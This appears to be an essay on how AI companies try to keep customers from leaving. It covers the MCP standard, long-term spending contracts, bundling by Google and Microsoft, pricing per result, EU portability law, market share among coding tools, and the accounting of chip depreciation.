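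AI companies might also use customers' data to improve their models, which would bring in more customers and more data. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study of early competition in AI, found this cycle largely absent. Businesses have been reluctant to let AI companies train on their private information, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that AI companies will find it hard to learn from customers who keep control of it. But if even one bank lets an AI company learn from its records, the company can use what it learned to serve other banks.

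Shared standards make developer tools less effective at keeping customers from leaving. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect assistants to files and applications, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. A retailer can write one connection to its order system and use it with any assistant that supports MCP, instead of writing a new one for each AI company.

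Customers can still become dependent on a vendor that supports a common standard if they also use the vendor's additions to it. In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, the entrepreneur Messer (2026) compares AI agents to Oracle databases. Oracle supported the standard database language SQL, but also offered its own extension, PL/SQL, which made many jobs easier. Over the years, customers wrote business rules in PL/SQL that they would have to rewrite if they left Oracle. Messer expects the software around a model to make leaving difficult in the same way.

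Claude Managed Agents could make it harder for customers to leave Anthropic. Anthropic runs the agents on its own service and keeps track of their work, while the customer chooses the tools, instructions and permissions. Sacra lists it as a beta product. A customer who leaves can keep their MCP connections but has to replace the system that runs the agents. Developers can avoid this by running agents on their own software, but then they have to maintain it.

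### Contracts and prepayment

Contracts can make leaving expensive even when switching takes no technical work. Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to several years and a minimum spend, as Kahn reported from its filing.

Suppose a company has promised to spend at least $100,000 a month with Anthropic and currently uses $150,000 worth of tokens. A rival offers to do the same work for 30% less. Without the contract, the company would save $45,000 a month by moving everything. With the contract, moving everything would leave it owing Anthropic $100,000 and the rival $105,000, which is $55,000 more than it pays now. It can still save $15,000 by moving only the $50,000 of work above the minimum. Until the contract ends, a rival can therefore compete only for usage above the minimum.

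Prepaid credits have a similar effect on a smaller scale. They discourage a customer from leaving only until the credits run out.

Most of Anthropic's revenue remains outside such commitments. Large buyers have been locked in before, and Narayanan and Kapur expect these buyers' purchasing departments to demand portability before they sign. *Contested Ground* suggests that businesses were already using several providers in 2025 because earlier technology had locked them in.

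A contract may also tie the customer to a cloud provider rather than to the AI company. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales and 48% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026 went through its cloud partners. A customer who has promised to spend money with Amazon's cloud business can spend it on Claude or on a competing model. The commitment helps Amazon keep the customer, but Anthropic still has to compete with every other model in Amazon's catalogue.

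### Bundling by Google and Microsoft

Google includes its Gemini assistant in Workspace, a package of email and office software, and Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365. Customers already pay for these packages, so the assistant appears to cost nothing extra. A rival has to persuade them to pay for a second assistant and go through another purchasing process.

Suppose a worker needs only one assistant and would pay up to $45 a month for Claude or $30 for Gemini. If each costs $20, she is $25 better off with Claude and $10 better off with Gemini, so she chooses Claude. If her employer's software already includes Gemini, she gets its $30 of value for free. She would then choose Claude only if it cost less than $15, even though she likes it just as much as before.

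Bundling makes an assistant easy to find but doesn't ensure that people use it. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues found in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* that only 17% of the Gemini app's monthly users opened it on a typical day in December 2025, compared with 43.5% for ChatGPT. Gemini earned about 60 cents a year per daily user, ChatGPT about $9 and Claude almost $28. Google could accept so little revenue from Gemini because it earns more than $260 billion a year from advertising, and Gemini may keep people from taking their searches elsewhere.

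Daily use is an imperfect measure of attachment. Claude's daily-use figure was only 19.5%, yet its users paid the most, probably because many of them used it for work. The data also cover phone apps and leave out Gemini inside Workspace and Search, where bundling should matter most. The data are therefore stronger evidence that free distribution hadn't displaced ChatGPT among consumers than that bundling fails in offices.

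Bundling is also limited to companies with other products to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete with Google and Microsoft while renting computing power from them. Cohen and colleagues note that using profits from one market to subsidise another can raise antitrust questions, though the legal line between aggressive competition and unlawful conduct is hard to draw.

### Skills and trust

People learn how to work with a particular product. A programmer who uses Claude Code every day knows its commands, which tasks it handles well and when to check its work. Someone who has AI do all their writing or coding may also become worse at doing it alone, but that makes them dependent on AI in general more than on one company.

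Much of the skill people gain with one AI tool transfers to another. A programmer who can describe a task clearly and check the result can do the same with Codex. Attachment to a model's manner can be a stronger reason to stay, but as with GPT-4o, it may not carry over to the company's next model.

Trust may matter more for work that is hard to judge. A company can test whether new code runs, but it may never learn whether a different assistant would have written better legal advice. Economists call services *credence goods* when buyers can't check their quality even afterwards. Buyers of legal or medical advice often rely on reputation, and Narayanan and Kapur suggest they may do the same with AI. A well-known company could then charge more than an unfamiliar rival with an equally good model.

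A supplier can lose that trust through one public mistake. Businesses can also rely less on trust by having experts compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The card data suggest that consumers care much more about having an AI service than about which company provides it. Trust is therefore likely to keep more customers in law or medicine than among people who ask a chatbot everyday questions.

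### Charging for results

An AI company could charge for each problem it solves instead of each token. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said that the company's revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". If it costs $6 to have a human employee settle a customer complaint, an AI company might charge $2 for each complaint its agent settles, even if the tokens cost only 20 cents.

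Charging for results lets a company earn more from customers who already find it hard to leave, but it doesn't by itself keep customers. A rival whose agent can settle the same complaints can offer to do so for $1, and the price will keep falling.

The company also has to measure results. If it charges for each complaint it settles, customers may put several problems into one complaint, and the agent may close complaints without solving them. Narayanan and Kapur think this kind of pricing is unlikely to spread soon, because the labs know too little about their customers' operations. The hourly charge for Claude Managed Agents is a smaller step away from token pricing, but customers pay it whether or not the agent succeeds.

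### What the law requires

European law gives customers some help in leaving. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets people obtain the personal data they provided to a company in a computer-readable form. This right covers a person's own messages more clearly than an assistant's conclusions about that person. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching and limits what they can charge for it.

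Other regulations can still limit data portability. Times of AI's *Google Gemini Can Now Import Your ChatGPT and Claude Chats* reports that Google at first didn't offer its import tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and attributes this to local data regulation. Users there had a legal right to export their data but couldn't use Google's simplest way to import it.

Competition authorities have mostly looked at the companies that supply AI developers. In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI laboratories could make it harder for the laboratories to change cloud supplier. Narayanan and Kapur want authorities to pay similar attention to products such as Claude Tag. They favour early rules on portability, shared standards and disclosure of switching costs, because changing products is harder once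 businesses depend on them.

US law offers less help to application developers whose suppliers start competing with them. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) explains that even a monopolist can often refuse to deal with a competitor. The paper supports a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but says such a law is unlikely soon.

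### Whether a product protects the model inside it

Coding tools are the clearest test of whether AI companies can keep customers from leaving, because some tools belong to the maker of the model and others let users choose between models. In March 2026 Brookings cited an estimate that GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code together held more than 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares. Copilot, which belongs to Microsoft, and Cursor, which began as an independent company, both offer models from several makers.

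Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a tool, and the tool's maker spends $12 of that on Claude tokens. If another model becomes good enough to do the same work for $4, the maker can switch and keep the extra $8. The programmer keeps the same screen, files and habits, so Anthropic can lose $12 a month in revenue without the maker losing a customer. The more attached the programmer is to the tool, the less likely they are to leave it to keep using Claude.

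Cursor similarly built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra, and can now serve customers without paying Anthropic for every request. Roo Code's users could also switch models without leaving the app, and OpenRouter's data showed them quickly taking up xAI's free coding model in 2025. Microsoft, long OpenAI's closest partner, added Claude to its office Copilot in September 2025.

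Claude Code gives Anthropic more protection because Anthropic controls both the tool and the model. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of business coding at 54%, much higher than the Brookings estimate, though the two may not measure the same market. PitchBook argues that Claude Code has become part of the automated systems companies use to test and release software, and that changing the model won't dislodge it. PitchBook expects benchmark leads to fade within six to twelve months and switching costs to last longer.

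The cost of switching tools does less to keep customers from leaving when a rival's lead is larger. Suppose a company has 1,000 programmers, and each needs two days, worth $1,600, to learn a new tool and set it up. Switching costs the company $1.6 million. If the new tool saves each programmer half an hour a month, worth $50, the company needs 32 months to recover the cost, and by then the models will have changed many times. If it saves three hours a month, the company recovers the cost in a little over five months. Switching costs can therefore keep customers on Claude Code when OpenAI has a short or small lead, but probably not when it has a large one.

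AI companies can also favour their own tools by cutting off competitors. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service". According to Brookings, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding-tool startup, in 2025 when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI that August and blocked xAI in January 2026. Google and OpenAI have narrower rules against using their services to develop competing models.

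Cutting off a tool maker works only if it can't find another good model. In early 2026, a tool maker could choose among several good models from American companies or use low-cost Chinese open-weight models. The threat of being cut off may even drive customers away sooner, because a company that fears losing Claude has a reason to prepare a replacement. Spellbook's shift to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market fits this pattern.

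### Higher profits or higher prices

If these methods work, AI companies could pay for new models from their earnings. Suppose again that a model earns $300 million of gross profit a month and is still $1.2 billion short of recovering its development cost when a rival matches it. If switching costs keep customers paying the old price for another four months, the model breaks even. That $1.2 billion comes from customers who, without switching costs, could have bought an equally good model for less.

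Lock-in can continue after a company has recovered the cost of developing a model, which lets the company keep charging the higher price or improve the product more slowly. The company may put the extra revenue into better models, as defenders of lock-in hope, but customers can't make it do so by threatening to leave. New companies would also find it harder to win enough customers to cover their own development costs.

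Narayanan and Kapur consider both outcomes harmful. If the laboratories' margins stay thin, investors could lose a great deal, and the damage could spread through financial markets. If the laboratories escape thin margins by trapping customers, every business that depends on AI would pay more, and a few companies could hold a lead that others struggle to challenge.

Railways and telecom companies left behind tracks and cables that other businesses could use for decades, often after the original investors had lost their money. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, so a crash might leave little for newcomers to buy cheaply. That estimate may be too low while chips are scarce, since Garicano and Saa-Requejo reported in 2026 that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips. In a crash, though, the same chips could lose value quickly.

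Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that accounting can help large companies win customers while hiding part of the cost. Suppose a company buys a $30,000 chip that will be useful for three years. The chip really costs $10,000 a year, but if the company spreads the price over six years, it reports only $5,000 a year. It can then offer businesses low prices and still appear to make money. By the time it has to replace the chip, its customers may have built their operations around its products and find it expensive to leave.

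Kshirsagar wants governments to support open-weight models with public computing power and rules that let products work together, because these models limit how far prices can rise. That limit is weaker for a business whose records, procedures and staff habits are tied to one agent. Such a business may pay more to stay even when a free model is available, because the model would replace only part of what it uses.
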